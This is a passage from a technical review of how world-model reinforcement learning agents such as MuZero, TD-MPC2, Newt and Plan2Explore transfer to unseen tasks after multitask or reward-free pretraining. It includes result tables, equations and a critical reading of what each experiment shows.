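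The agents also handled new goal positions in Meta-World well. On ML-1, MuZero succeeded 100% of the time at reaching, pushing and pick-and-place, and Q-learning succeeded at least 97.5% of the time. In these tests, the agents received object positions directly instead of images.

New tasks were much harder. For ML-10 and ML-45, Anand and colleagues trained the agents from camera images for 50 million steps, using dense rewards, which score progress at every step instead of only at completion. They then tested the agents on the five held-out tasks, first zero-shot and then after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

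| Agent | ML-10 training | ML-10 zero-shot | ML-10 fine-tuned | ML-45 training | ML-45 zero-shot | ML-45 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 10.8 | 78.1 |
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 18.5 | 81.7 |
| MuZero + contrastive | 78.1 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 77.3 |
| MuZero + self-predictive | 82.5 | 17.8 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 77.2 |

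MuZero's success rate fell from 97.6% on the training tasks to 26.5% on the held-out tasks in ML-10, and from 77.2% to 17.7% in ML-45. Each benchmark has only five held-out tasks, so each task contributes up to 20 percentage points to the average. An average of 26.5% could mean that MuZero solved one task reliably and another about a third of the time, or that it occasionally solved all five. If most of the success came from the door-closing task, MuZero might not have needed much new behaviour.

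Anand and colleagues attribute MuZero's lead over Q-learning to planning. This is convincing for ML-10, where MuZero kept 27% of its training success rate on the new tasks and Q-learning kept only 8%. On ML-45, MuZero kept 23% and Q-learning 19%, so much of MuZero's lead there could come from learning the training tasks better.

Self-supervision gave no clear benefit, although it had worked very well on Procgen. The contrastive and self-predictive losses lowered zero-shot success on both benchmarks, but they also lowered success on the training tasks by a broadly similar proportion. They may have interfered with learning the robot tasks, and if so, these two agents provide little evidence about whether a richer internal state transfers better. The reconstruction agent is a fairer test because it did about as well as plain MuZero in training. Its zero-shot scores differed from MuZero's by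 at most 1.5 points, which is too little to interpret when the ML-10 figures for each agent come from two training runs.

After 10 million steps of fine-tuning, MuZero reached success rates of 94.1% on ML-10's held-out tasks and 76.7% on ML-45's, close to its rates on the training tasks. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Anand and colleagues also trained agents from scratch on the held-out tasks. They compared cumulative regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of full success during fine-tuning, which is lower when the agent learns faster. Pretrained agents had lower regret than agents trained from scratch, and MuZero had lower regret than Q-learning, though only slightly on ML-45. Anand and colleagues call this "weak positive transfer". Q-learning's final success rate on ML-45 was 78.1%, slightly higher than MuZero's.

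### Four explanations for the gap

Anand and colleagues suggested four reasons for the weak transfer, which correspond to three of the four failure causes described in the theory section.

| Their explanation | Failure cause |
|---|---|
| The model learned from data that the training tasks produced, so it may be inaccurate elsewhere | Wrong predictions |
| Training on rewards and values may have over-represented the features that mattered for the old tasks | Dropped information |
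| During fine-tuning, the agent must discover the new reward by exploring, even if it knows the dynamics | Unknown reward |
| The agent sees only the last 15 frames, which may be too few to work out the task | Unknown reward |

Anand and colleagues' list omits outdated values and priors, which is surprising because MuZero's search relies on both. ML-10 trains the agent to close a drawer and then tests whether it can open one. In the zero-shot test, MuZero does not receive the new reward function, so it plans with the reward predictor, value function and policy prior it learned from the ten training tasks. Apart from the images, its only information about the new task is a record of recent rewards, which Anand and colleagues included because it helped the agent tell the training tasks apart. Recognising one of ten familiar tasks is easier than inferring an unfamiliar reward, so an agent with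 a perfect dynamics model could still fail this test.

The success rates don't show which explanation is right. An agent with an incentive to keep more information, through reconstruction, did no better, which is some evidence that dropped information wasn't the only problem. But the result would be the same if reconstruction had preserved the right details and an old value function had then steered the planner away from them. The success of fine-tuning is consistent with all four causes, because further training supplies new data, reshapes the internal state, updates the values and prior, and gives the agent time to discover the reward. On ML-45, unfamiliar objects could also explain failure.

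Anand and colleagues concluded that a good world model is not always sufficient for good generalisation. The theory supports this, but their Meta-World experiment doesn't establish it, because success rates alone don't show whether the models were good on the held-out tasks. The images they decoded from the models' internal states came from two Procgen games, not from Meta-World. The Meta-World experiment does establish that the gap exists, is far larger for new tasks than for new goal positions, and narrows with fine-tuning.

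### Why the meta-learning scores are not a fair comparison

Two older model-free meta-learning methods, MAML and RL², appear to have done better on the same held-out tasks, according to results that Anand and colleagues quote from earlier work. MAML learns starting weights from which a few updates on a new task will produce a good policy. RL² trains a network whose memory carries over between episodes of one task, so it can use early episodes to infer what later ones require.

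| Method | ML-10 training | ML-10 test | ML-45 training | ML-45 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, after adaptation | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL², after adaptation | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| MuZero, zero-shot | 97.6% | 26.5% | 77.2% | 17.7% |

The methods were trained and tested under very different conditions. MAML and RL² trained for about 400 million steps, eight times as many as MuZero, and received the positions of objects directly instead of camera images. They could also gather experience on each new task before being scored. *METTA* describes the usual setup, in which a trial consists of several episodes of the same kind of task. Objects and goals may move between episodes, so the agent mainly carries over its knowledge of which task it faces and how the objects behave. A meta-learner can use its first episodes to find out, for example, that a lever has to move,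 while zero-shot MuZero has to infer this within 15 frames. MuZero's fine-tuned scores are not a better comparison, because fine-tuning took 10 million steps, far more than a few-shot test allows.

These scores show that model-free agents also do worse on held-out tasks than on training tasks, but not that they generalise better or that world models are a hindrance. RL²'s success rate fell from 86.9% to 35.8% on ML-10, even though it had trained specifically to identify tasks from earlier episodes. MAML's success rate hardly fell on ML-45, but it had less room to fall because MAML had mastered only about 41% of the training tasks.

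Anand and colleagues suspected that meta-learning might teach an agent to explore a new task efficiently, which an ordinary world-model agent never has to learn. If so, the two approaches could complement each other, with the agent using meta-learned exploration to discover the reward and the world model to help it act on what it found.

### TD-MPC2 with a little practice

In the TD-MPC2 paper, Hansen and colleagues tested how much a world-model agent gains from much less practice. They pretrained a 19-million-parameter version on 70 tasks from Meta-World and DMControl, a suite in which simulated bodies walk, run, swim or balance. They then fine-tuned the whole agent separately on each of ten held-out tasks, five from each suite, for 20,000 steps, starting with no stored experience.

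The pretrained agents scored about twice as high as agents trained from scratch. This is much clearer evidence that pretraining helped than a high score after 10 million steps would be, because the agents trained from scratch had little time to catch up. Hansen and colleagues called the result exploratory and described fine-tuning world models as an open research problem. They updated every part of the agent together, so the improvement could come from a better dynamics model, a helpful policy prior, or network weights that were easier to train than random ones.

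Hansen and colleagues plotted the vectors that TD-MPC2 uses to represent tasks and found that tasks with the same body or objects, such as opening and closing a door, lay close together. Similar objectives, such as walking or running, mattered less. This makes sense for an agent that has to predict movement, but it suggests another difficulty, because a vector borrowed from a training task describes a new reward poorly. If the agent starts the held-out task of closing a door with the vector for opening one, the vector identifies the right object but the wrong objective.

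### Newt and its 200 tasks

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) increased the number of training tasks to 200. Its benchmark, MMBench, covers ten groups of tasks, including robot-arm control, walking, mazes and arcade games. Its agent, Newt, extends TD-MPC2 and has 20 million parameters. Newt first learns from 10–40 demonstrations of each task, then trains by practice for 100 million steps in total, or 500,000 per task.

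Newt takes a written instruction for each task, whereas TD-MPC2 needs someone to choose a task vector for each unseen task. The instruction describes the body, such as a Franka robot arm with a two-finger gripper, and the job, such as "Open the sliding door." CLIP, a pretrained language encoder, turns the instruction into a vector $g$, which is an input to Newt's own encoder, dynamics model, reward predictor, value function and policy prior. On the training tasks, Newt averaged 0.438 with instructions and 0.371 without them, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success rates with normalised returns. The difference was greatest where the task can't be identified from the scene alone, as in RoboDesk.

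All of these parts except the policy prior learn together by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\lambda^t\left[\lVert z'_t-\operatorname{sg}(h(s'_t,g))\rVert^2+\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\right]$$

The first term compares the predicted next internal state $z'_t$ with the encoder $h$'s summary of the actual next observation $s'_t$. The symbol sg means that training treats this summary as a fixed target, which helps prevent the encoder from making prediction trivial by mapping every observation to the same state. The other two terms are cross-entropy losses, which penalise errors in the predicted reward $\hat r_t$ and value $\hat q_t$. The factor λ, set to 0.5, gives less weight to predictions further ahead. In practice each term also has its own weight. The target for the value is

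$$q_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q(z'_t,\,p(z'_t,g),\,g)$$

where $p$ is the policy prior and $Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the value function. The values therefore describe what happens if the agent goes on behaving as its policy prior suggests.

Newt plans three steps ahead. In each of six rounds, it evaluates 512 candidate action sequences, 24 of which come from the policy prior. For tasks without a standard discount factor, the authors calculate one from the episode length, which gives γ = 0.95 for 100 steps and γ = 0.99 for 500. In the theory section's constant-reward example, which also has a three-step horizon, the value function supplied about 97% of a plan's score at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, it would still supply 86%.

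Immediately after learning from demonstrations, Newt did worse when it planned than when it followed its policy prior directly. The authors attribute this to an inaccurate value function, and they had to bias the planner towards the policy prior for the first 12% of training. The value function was undertrained rather than left over from an old reward, but the theory predicts that either problem would make planning worse.

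Hansen and colleagues then tested Newt on 20 held-out tasks, first zero-shot and then with fine-tuning on each task separately, without demonstrations.

| Agent | Zero-shot | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on 200 tasks | 0.192 | 0.868 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.013 | 0.480 |

The zero-shot score is well above an untrained network's, but it is less than half of Newt's average of 0.438 on its training tasks. Fine-tuning helped greatly, and the comparison at 100,000 steps is the best evidence among these experiments that pretraining speeds up learning. The final score of 0.868 comes from fine-tuned agents that each had to do only one task, and the held-out tasks seem to have been somewhat easier than the training tasks. Separate TD-MPC2 agents trained for 100,000 steps each averaged 0.38 on the 200 training tasks, compared with 0.480 for Newt trained from scratch on the held-out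 ones. The final score therefore doesn't show that Newt does better on new tasks than on old ones.

The held-out tasks include new bodies and objects as well as new objectives, so they don't isolate the effect of a new reward. In a separate test on eight of its training tasks, Newt carried out long plans without any feedback from the environment. On four of them, including picking up a screwdriver and finding a way through a maze, it kept 60% of its normal performance on average after 24 steps, eight times its planning horizon. On the other four, including walking and an Atari game, it kept 24% after 48 steps. The dynamics model had evidently learned something useful beyond its three-step horizon, at least for behaviour it had practised. Because the test used only training tasks, it can't establish whether errors in the dynamics model limited performance on the held-out ones.

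In *Newt*, the model card for the released agents, Hansen lists unseen tasks as out of scope and expects that most will need some fine-tuning.

### What happens when only the instruction changes

A smaller experiment with Newt comes closer to separating the causes of failure. Hansen and colleagues took ten unseen manipulation tasks and replaced the object's name in the instruction with "cube", a word that appeared in Newt's training but was wrong for these tasks. They changed nothing else and ran 100 trials per task.

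| Type of task | Correct but unfamiliar noun | Incorrect noun "cube" |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Picking | 10.5% | 0% |

In the pushing tasks, success rose from 0.3% to 21.0% even though the objects, the true reward and the agent's weights were identical in both conditions. Newt could therefore do the task about a fifth of the time, but it almost never succeeded when given the correct instruction. Someone who saw only the 0.3% score might have concluded that the world model couldn't predict how the new objects would slide.

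The main explanation is probably unknown reward, meaning that the agent could push the object but didn't recognise that this was the task. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the dynamics model also takes the instruction vector as an input, so an unfamiliar noun could have corrupted its predictions of movement too. A version of Newt in which only the reward predictor, value function and policy prior received the instruction would help to distinguish the two explanations.

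Picking showed the opposite pattern, with success falling from 10.5% to zero. The range of training tasks may explain the difference. Newt's training tasks from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, include picking up 13 kinds of object other than cubes, such as a banana, a fork and a mug, but the only object it pushes in them is a cube. Newt may have learned to use the noun to decide how to grip an object, which would help it handle new nouns but would make a wrong noun harmful. The pushing tasks used only one noun, so they gave it no training in how the instruction should vary with the object. Hansen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it implies that an agent needs variety in its task descriptions as well as in its tasks.

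Even when the instruction contained an incorrect word that helped, Newt failed 79% of its pushing attempts, so misreading the instruction explains at most part of the problem. The main zero-shot score of 0.192 was measured with correct but unfamiliar instructions, so it reflects both language and control failures.

### Whether more training tasks close the gap

Training on more varied levels clearly helps agents handle new layouts. When Anand and colleagues increased the number of Procgen training levels, MuZero's score on new levels rose from 0.07 with 10 levels to 0.29 with 100, 0.50 with 500 and 0.68 with an unlimited supply. Its training score stayed at about 0.72 throughout, so the gap between training and test scores almost disappeared. The scores for 10 and 100 levels come from one training run each, and the score for unlimited levels from two, but the trend is too large to be due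 to chance.

There is no equivalent curve for new reward functions. MuZero's zero-shot success was 26.5% after training on ten Meta-World tasks (ML-10) and 17.7% after training on 45 (ML-45), but the extra tasks didn't necessarily cause the drop. The two benchmarks hold out different tasks, and ML-45's held-out tasks involve objects that its training tasks lack. Both agents also trained for 50 million steps in total, or about 5 million per task on ML-10 and 1.1 million on ML-45.

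Comparing TD-MPC2 with Newt doesn't isolate the effect of the number of training tasks either. Newt trained on almost three times as many, but it also had instructions, demonstrations and direct practice, and was tested on different held-out tasks. A proper test would change only the number of training tasks and keep the held-out tasks and the practice per training task fixed, which none of these three experiments did.

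In the TD-MPC2 paper, Hansen and colleagues wrote that the broad generalisation they had in mind would probably need several orders of magnitude more tasks than were available. Their largest training set had 80 tasks. Even two orders of magnitude more would be 8,000, so Newt's 200 tasks barely test the prediction. In the Newt paper, they expect transfer to improve as training data grows.

Training on more tasks may not be enough if the tasks are too similar. In the theory section's drawer example, adding more drawer tasks taught a value-equivalent model nothing about the block. Two hundred tasks that each depend on a different aspect of the scene could be more useful than 2,000 variations on opening things. Newt's difficulty with pushing instructions also suggests that variety matters, because its 200 tasks included too few ways of describing a push.

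Training one network on more tasks can also lower its performance. With the same total practice, 200 separate TD-MPC2 agents averaged 0.65 on MMBench's training tasks, compared with 0.44 for Newt. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe failure in UniZero, a descendant of MuZero that predicts with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One UniZero model trained on eight Atari games mastered Pong, but its performance on Seaquest improved and then collapsed. At the same time, many of the network's units became inactive, a sign that it was losing its ability to learn. The paper's own model, ScaleZero, avoids this by sending different inputs through different specialised parts of the network. Across 26 Atari games, it achieved a mean human-normalised score of 0.39, compared with 0.38 for 26 separate UniZero agents.

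Many newer multitask agents address this problem of learning all the tasks at once and don't test transfer. Pu and colleagues scored ScaleZero on the 48 tasks it had trained on, and the multitask experiments in *UniZero* (2024) likewise train and evaluate one model on a shared set of Atari games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 74.5% success on Meta-World from camera images after 300,000 steps per task. Its total of 15 million steps equals 300,000 for each of the 50 tasks, so none was held out. This score is therefore comparable with MuZero's 77.2% on its ML-45 training tasks, not its 17.7% on held-out ones.

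*Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) takes TD-MPC2 agents trained on 70 tasks and adapts them to ten held-out tasks simultaneously, with the goal of preserving their performance on the original 70. The earlier fine-tuning experiments with TD-MPC2 and Newt produced a separate specialist for each new task. A robot that had to learn to push a block without forgetting how to open drawers would need this kind of adaptation.

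Showing the agent what to do avoids much of the task-identification problem. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) tests a world-action model, a robot policy that predicts future states together with its actions, on ML-10's five held-out tasks. The model receives one demonstration of the new task and the positions of objects from the simulator, and its weights stay fixed. In one test, where the demonstration used a different arrangement of the same objects, one variant of the model closed the door in 100% of trials and swept the puck into the hole in 93.3%, but placed the puck on the shelf in only 50%. These results can't be compared with MuZero's zero-shot scores, because a demonstration provides much more information than a reward function, including a sequence of movements that works. They do suggest that identifying the task can be enough for some of ML-10's held-out tasks but not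 for others.

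## Experiments that pretrain without any task reward

In reward-free pretraining, an agent explores before it receives any reward function, which could fill the gaps that a fixed set of training tasks leaves in the data. Jin and colleagues' algorithm did this by targeting each state in turn. Neural-network agents instead pursue an intrinsic reward, which is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Researchers often call this bonus curiosity.

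In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested it on running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. It ran forward well, but on the new tasks it did no better than an agent trained on random movements. Their own agent, Plan2Explore, had explored with the same simulated cheetah without a task, and it did better on all three. An outdated value function is an unlikely explanation for Dreamer's poor results, because the zero-shot procedure trains a new actor and critic for each new reward. Poor data coverage is more likely, because a cheetah learning to run forward produces very little data about backflips.

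### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) is a simple way to reward unfamiliar observations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe a procedure with two neural networks:

1. Give a target network $f$ random weights and never train it. It converts each observation $x$ into a vector with no particular meaning.
2. Train a predictor network $\hat f$ to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent has collected.
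3. Pay the agent the predictor's error as a reward.
4. Divide this reward by a running estimate of its typical size, so that it stays on a consistent scale.

The reward before rescaling is

$$\lVert \hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert^2$$

The predictor is accurate only on observations like those it has trained on. An arm that has pressed a button hundreds of times therefore gets almost no reward for pressing it again, but it gets a large reward for its first view into an open drawer. That reward shrinks as the drawer becomes familiar.

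Some earlier methods rewarded errors in predicting the next observation, which can trap an agent in front of anything random. Such an agent could toss a coin forever, because the outcome never becomes predictable. RND bases its reward only on how unfamiliar the current observation is, and both sides of the coin soon become familiar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, RND agents that never saw the game's score consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

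### Plan2Explore

Plan2Explore looks for places where its predictions are uncertain. Alongside its world model, it trains five small networks to predict the encoder's summary of the next image from the current internal state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$D(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar\mu(s_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction, and $K=5$. The networks start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so their predictions differ where data is scarce but converge with enough data. This holds even for random events, because all five networks learn to predict the average outcome.

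The agent can compute this reward without the next observation, so it can train its exploration policy in imagination and head for uncertain states several steps beyond any it has visited. On the cheetah's running task, a version that could look only one step beyond its stored experience later scored 9, compared with 784 for the full method.

For a new task, Sekar and colleagues apply its reward function to all the stored experience, train a reward predictor on the results, and train a new actor and critic inside the world model. The agent doesn't need to interact with the environment again.

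They tested this on 20 DMControl tasks, using camera images and three training runs per experiment. After 3.5 million steps of exploration, Plan2Explore averaged 564, compared with 342 for random exploration and 695 for Dreamer agents that had received the task reward throughout. Plan2Explore thus reached 81% of Dreamer's average without practising any of the tasks. Results varied widely by task. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop, by 433 to 337, but scored only 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged robot walk. On three tasks of turning an object with a simulated finger, random exploration scored higher than Plan2Explore.

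### Crossing model-based and model-free learning

Walker and colleagues tested whether an agent needs a world model to benefit from exploration, which these comparisons don't show. They pretrained two agents with RND and no task reward. One was MuZero with a self-predictive loss, and the other was a Q-learning agent whose encoder and prediction heads (the output layers that estimate quantities such as reward and value) had the same architecture as MuZero's. In MuZero, the RND error replaced the task reward, so the agent learned to predict where it would find novelty and planned towards it.

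They then fine-tuned each pretrained agent as both types of agent, using only the task reward. When they switched types, they transferred the encoder and the prediction heads but no dynamics model, because the Q-learning agent has none. On Crafter, the agents explored for 150 million steps and then fine-tuned for 1 million.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
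| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The agent that was model-based in both phases did best on both measures. Replacing either phase with its model-free version cut the score by at least 46%. The two measures rank the agents that mix model-based and model-free phases differently because the score covers every episode during fine-tuning and gives more weight to rare achievements, while the final reward reflects how much the agent achieves per episode at the end.

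Model-free pretraining may have been at a disadvantage both because it provided no dynamics model and because it explored less effectively, unlocking fewer achievements before fine-tuning began. The table can't separate these effects.

The comparison with no pretraining probably overstates the benefit. The agent without pretraining used the pretraining settings, in which 80% of the training data was replayed experience, compared with 99% during fine-tuning. The pretrained agents therefore probably learned more from each new step. DreamerV3 scored 14.5 with no pretraining, which is within the margin of error of 16.4.

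Crafter also suits curiosity unusually well. It gives 1 point for each achievement the first time it occurs in an episode, so an agent that tries many different things already does much of what Crafter rewards. A large gain on Crafter therefore doesn't imply a similar gain on a task such as closing a drawer.

### The same desk, and then new objects

RoboDesk is a cleaner test because only the reward changes. Walker and colleagues gave their agents camera images and a reward only for success. Model-based pretraining beat model-free pretraining. It also helped the agent learn faster than training from scratch, but did not raise its final success rate. The benefit was clearest on harder tasks, such as lifting the ball or putting a flat block on the shelf, and small on easy ones, such as opening the drawer. Each task had three runs, so the average across tasks is more reliable than these differences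 between them.

This pattern makes sense if pretraining mainly reduces how much practice an agent needs. An agent that starts from scratch eventually learns how the ball behaves too, and after that the pretrained agent has little advantage.

On ML-10, the agents explored the training environments and then learned the held-out tasks, including those with new objects. Model-based pretraining gave a small advantage that disappeared by about 20 million of the roughly 85 million frames. Model-free pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Walker and colleagues suggest that the agent could reuse only its knowledge of the arm, which wasn't enough. The learning rate may also have contributed, because the pretrained agents started fine-tuning at a tenth of the rate used for agents trained from scratch.

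The length of fine-tuning also differed between the Crafter and ML-10 tests, so their results don't establish that transfer works well in familiar environments and badly with new objects. The Crafter test ended after 1 million steps, while the advantage on ML-10 lasted many times longer than that before it faded. A longer Crafter test might have shown the same convergence.

### Which parts of the agent carry the benefit

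Walker and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the pretrained agent on Crafter with some parts reset to random weights, to find out what the agent was reusing. The table starts with the encoder alone and adds one part at a time.

| Part carried over | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Starting point |
| Reward and value heads for the current state | No visible change |
| Policy prior | Clear improvement |
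| Dynamics model | Further improvement |
| Heads that make predictions for imagined states | Small further improvement |

The dynamics model therefore contributed something that the encoder and policy prior couldn't. The policy prior mattered too, and Walker and colleagues suggest that methods like Plan2Explore, which transfer only the model, might benefit from also transferring a policy. Because they added the parts in a fixed order, the measured effect of each part could depend on which parts they had already added.

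The policy prior was useful here despite the warning about outdated priors in the theory section, probably because of what it had learned to do. An agent exploring Crafter learns to move around, gather materials and try things out, which helps with many rewards.

The reward and value heads had learned to predict novelty, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help with Crafter's achievements. The ablation also doesn't show that old values are harmless in general, because the agents had a million steps to correct them and had no values from a competing task. The heads for imagined states, which feed the search directly, were tested only as a group.

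### What the experiments rule in and out

Exploration mainly helps by correcting wrong predictions. The contrast between RoboDesk and ML-10 fits that account, but Walker and colleagues didn't compare the dynamics model's accuracy on the two. Their experiments provide little evidence about information the encoder drops, because every agent trained with a self-predictive loss, and the RND loss also pushed the encoder to retain whatever the random target network responded to. Testing this would require a comparison with an agent trained without these losses.

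Walker and colleagues differ most from Sekar and colleagues in not assuming access to a reward function that can score old data. Suppose the arm opened the drawer 50 times while exploring, and the new task is to open the drawer. Plan2Explore can label those 50 occasions as successes and learn what the task rewards before acting again. Walker and colleagues' agent has to open the drawer again and receive the reward. Because RoboDesk's rewards are sparse, the agent gets no information about the task until its first success. Its modest gains on RoboDesk may therefore understate how useful the world model was.

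Labelling old experience is easy in a simulator, where a program can check the position of every object. On a physical robot, someone has to supply a rule that recognises success from the recorded images. Labelling also helps only if the old experience covers the new task. If the task is to open a drawer and the arm never did so while exploring, every label is zero and the reward predictor has no successes to learn from.

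### A pretrained model with a fresh policy

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, come closer to isolating the world model. They pretrained Dreamer agents with 24 different intrinsic rewards, including RND and ensemble disagreement. Task rewards could train a separate reward predictor during this phase but couldn't affect the world model or the exploration policy. Before fine-tuning, they replaced the actor, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones, so the old policy and value estimates couldn't help or hinder later learning.

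One of their environments was Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best agent's zero-shot return was 51% of the return of an agent trained on the task. With 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, the best agent reached a return of 15.8, compared with 5.9 for training from scratch. These returns are total rewards per episode, so they aren't comparable with the Crafter score of 16.4. This agent's intrinsic reward, Never Give Up, multiplies RND by a measure of novelty within the current episode.

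An agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match that return, so pretraining saved about 2.6 million steps of task practice. Pretraining itself took 5 million steps of exploration, so it would reduce the total number of steps only if at least two tasks with similar savings shared the same model. The agents also kept their stored exploration data, so the result isn't due to the world model alone.

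In Craftax, increasing the new policy's training inside the model from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved its zero-shot return but made it adapt less well to real experience afterwards. By 500,000 updates, zero-shot return had stopped improving and adaptation was much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy gets stuck in the parts of the game that the model already predicts well. If so, even a policy trained on the correct reward can become a bad starting point when the model is incomplete.

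They also tested a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. After 1 million steps, the agent pretrained with RND opened the microwave every time. None of the 24 methods opened the hinged cabinet, and only one succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. The kitchen was the same during exploration and for every test task, so new objects can't explain these failures.

### Getting robots to handle objects

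Curiosity doesn't necessarily lead a robot to the events that people care about, because an unusual arm position can be as novel as an open drawer. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) found that when exploring RoboDesk, Plan2Explore mostly stretched its arm, while an RND agent mostly moved around the centre of the desk and hit the buttons there. Their own method trained a reward on GPT-4's judgements of which of two images was more interesting, and combined this with ensemble disagreement. Over 1 million steps and three runs, their agent interacted with most objects more often than either alternative.

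MiniHack, a dungeon game, was the only environment where Sancaktar and colleagues tested how well pretrained agents learn later tasks. There, agents pretrained with their method were faster than agents trained from scratch at learning to open a door or a chest with a key. Agents pretrained with Plan2Explore weren't consistently faster. The RoboDesk results therefore show richer exploration, but not yet better transfer to RoboDesk tasks.

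Physical robots can collect exploratory data by playing. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model generate instructions based on the scene, such as pushing or stacking an object, which a vision-language-action model attempted. They varied the instructions' wording to make the robot behave less predictably. The system could run unattended for up to eight hours and collected 30 hours of data for training a video world model.

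A model trained on six hours of robot play and one trained on six hours of human demonstrations predicted successful actions about equally well. On missed grasps, the play-trained model's error was 18% lower on a measure of visual difference. The demonstration-trained model often predicted success when the real robot had failed. This is a serious fault in a model used for reinforcement learning, because a policy can collect imagined reward for grasps that don't work.

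Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning inside the play-trained model to improve policies for two tasks. The reward came from a predictor of task progress trained on a few demonstrations. They report that success on the real robot improved by up to 65%. Gains were smaller in the demonstration-trained model, and training there could lower success on the real robot as the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. This is evidence that a model trained without task rewards can be used to improve policies with a reward supplied later. It doesn't show that a robot can learn an unfamiliar task from its reward alone, because each starting policy had already learned from a few demonstrations of its task.

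Varied data alone was not enough for accurate predictions. Yin and colleagues also asked people to play freely with the objects by remote control, and the model trained on this data was the worst at predicting how often different policies would succeed. They suspect that the human movements differed too much from the policies' movements. Wang and colleagues recommend using both play and demonstrations, because play includes more contacts, failures and recoveries, while demonstrations contain the purposeful sequences that play may lack.

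## Measurements of what the learned models predict and represent

Researchers compare a trained agent's predictions with what actually happens, or train a second network to recover facts about the scene from the agent's internal state. These measurements can help distinguish wrong predictions from lost information, which success rates alone can't do.

### Errors on actions the agent rarely takes

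He and colleagues checked MuZero's predictions in three environments. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. MuZero's value-equivalent model doesn't have to reproduce the real states, so they tested only whether it predicted the right total reward. For a sequence of $h$ actions starting at time $t$, the value prediction error is

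$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k}\right|$$

where $r$ is the reward that the actions really earn and $u$ is the reward that the model predicts for them. If three actions earn 1 each and the model predicts 1, 1 and 0, the error at γ = 0.99 is about 0.98.

Even for the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero only over short horizons. It grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

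Many of those sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose. A more informative test used models saved at different points in training to evaluate the policies the same agent followed at other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy the agent followed when the model was saved. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps leave little time for rewards to differ.

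The same problem should arise with a new task, but He and colleagues never changed the reward function, and their measure combines errors in the dynamics with errors in the reward predictor. They also caution that the results may not apply to agents with additional self-supervised losses.

### Planning without the policy prior

He et al. next tested whether the learned model was good enough to plan with by itself. They replaced the value function with random rollouts in the model and, in some runs, also replaced the policy prior with a uniform one.

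| Environment | Learned model without the prior | Learned model with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works partly | Beats the prior acting alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior acting alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Doesn't beat the prior acting alone |

Search with the prior succeeded only when it ran enough simulations per move. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the same search improved on the prior much more when it used the true dynamics, so errors in the learned model were limiting the improvement.

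The prior influences the search through the rule for choosing which action to simulate next. At an internal state $z$, MuZero picks the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the current value estimate, $\pi$ is the policy prior, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ is almost constant. Suppose the prior gives 99% to moving towards the drawer and 1% to moving towards the block, and both have the same value estimate. The search then tries the drawer about 98 times before it tries the block once. With the 50 simulations per move that MuZero uses for Atari, it would never try the block.

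In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the prior kept simulated trajectories closer to the actions it rates as likely, and that the model's error was lower on these trajectories. This makes sense because the prior and the model's training data both come from the agent's past behaviour, so the model predicts the results of most of these actions well.

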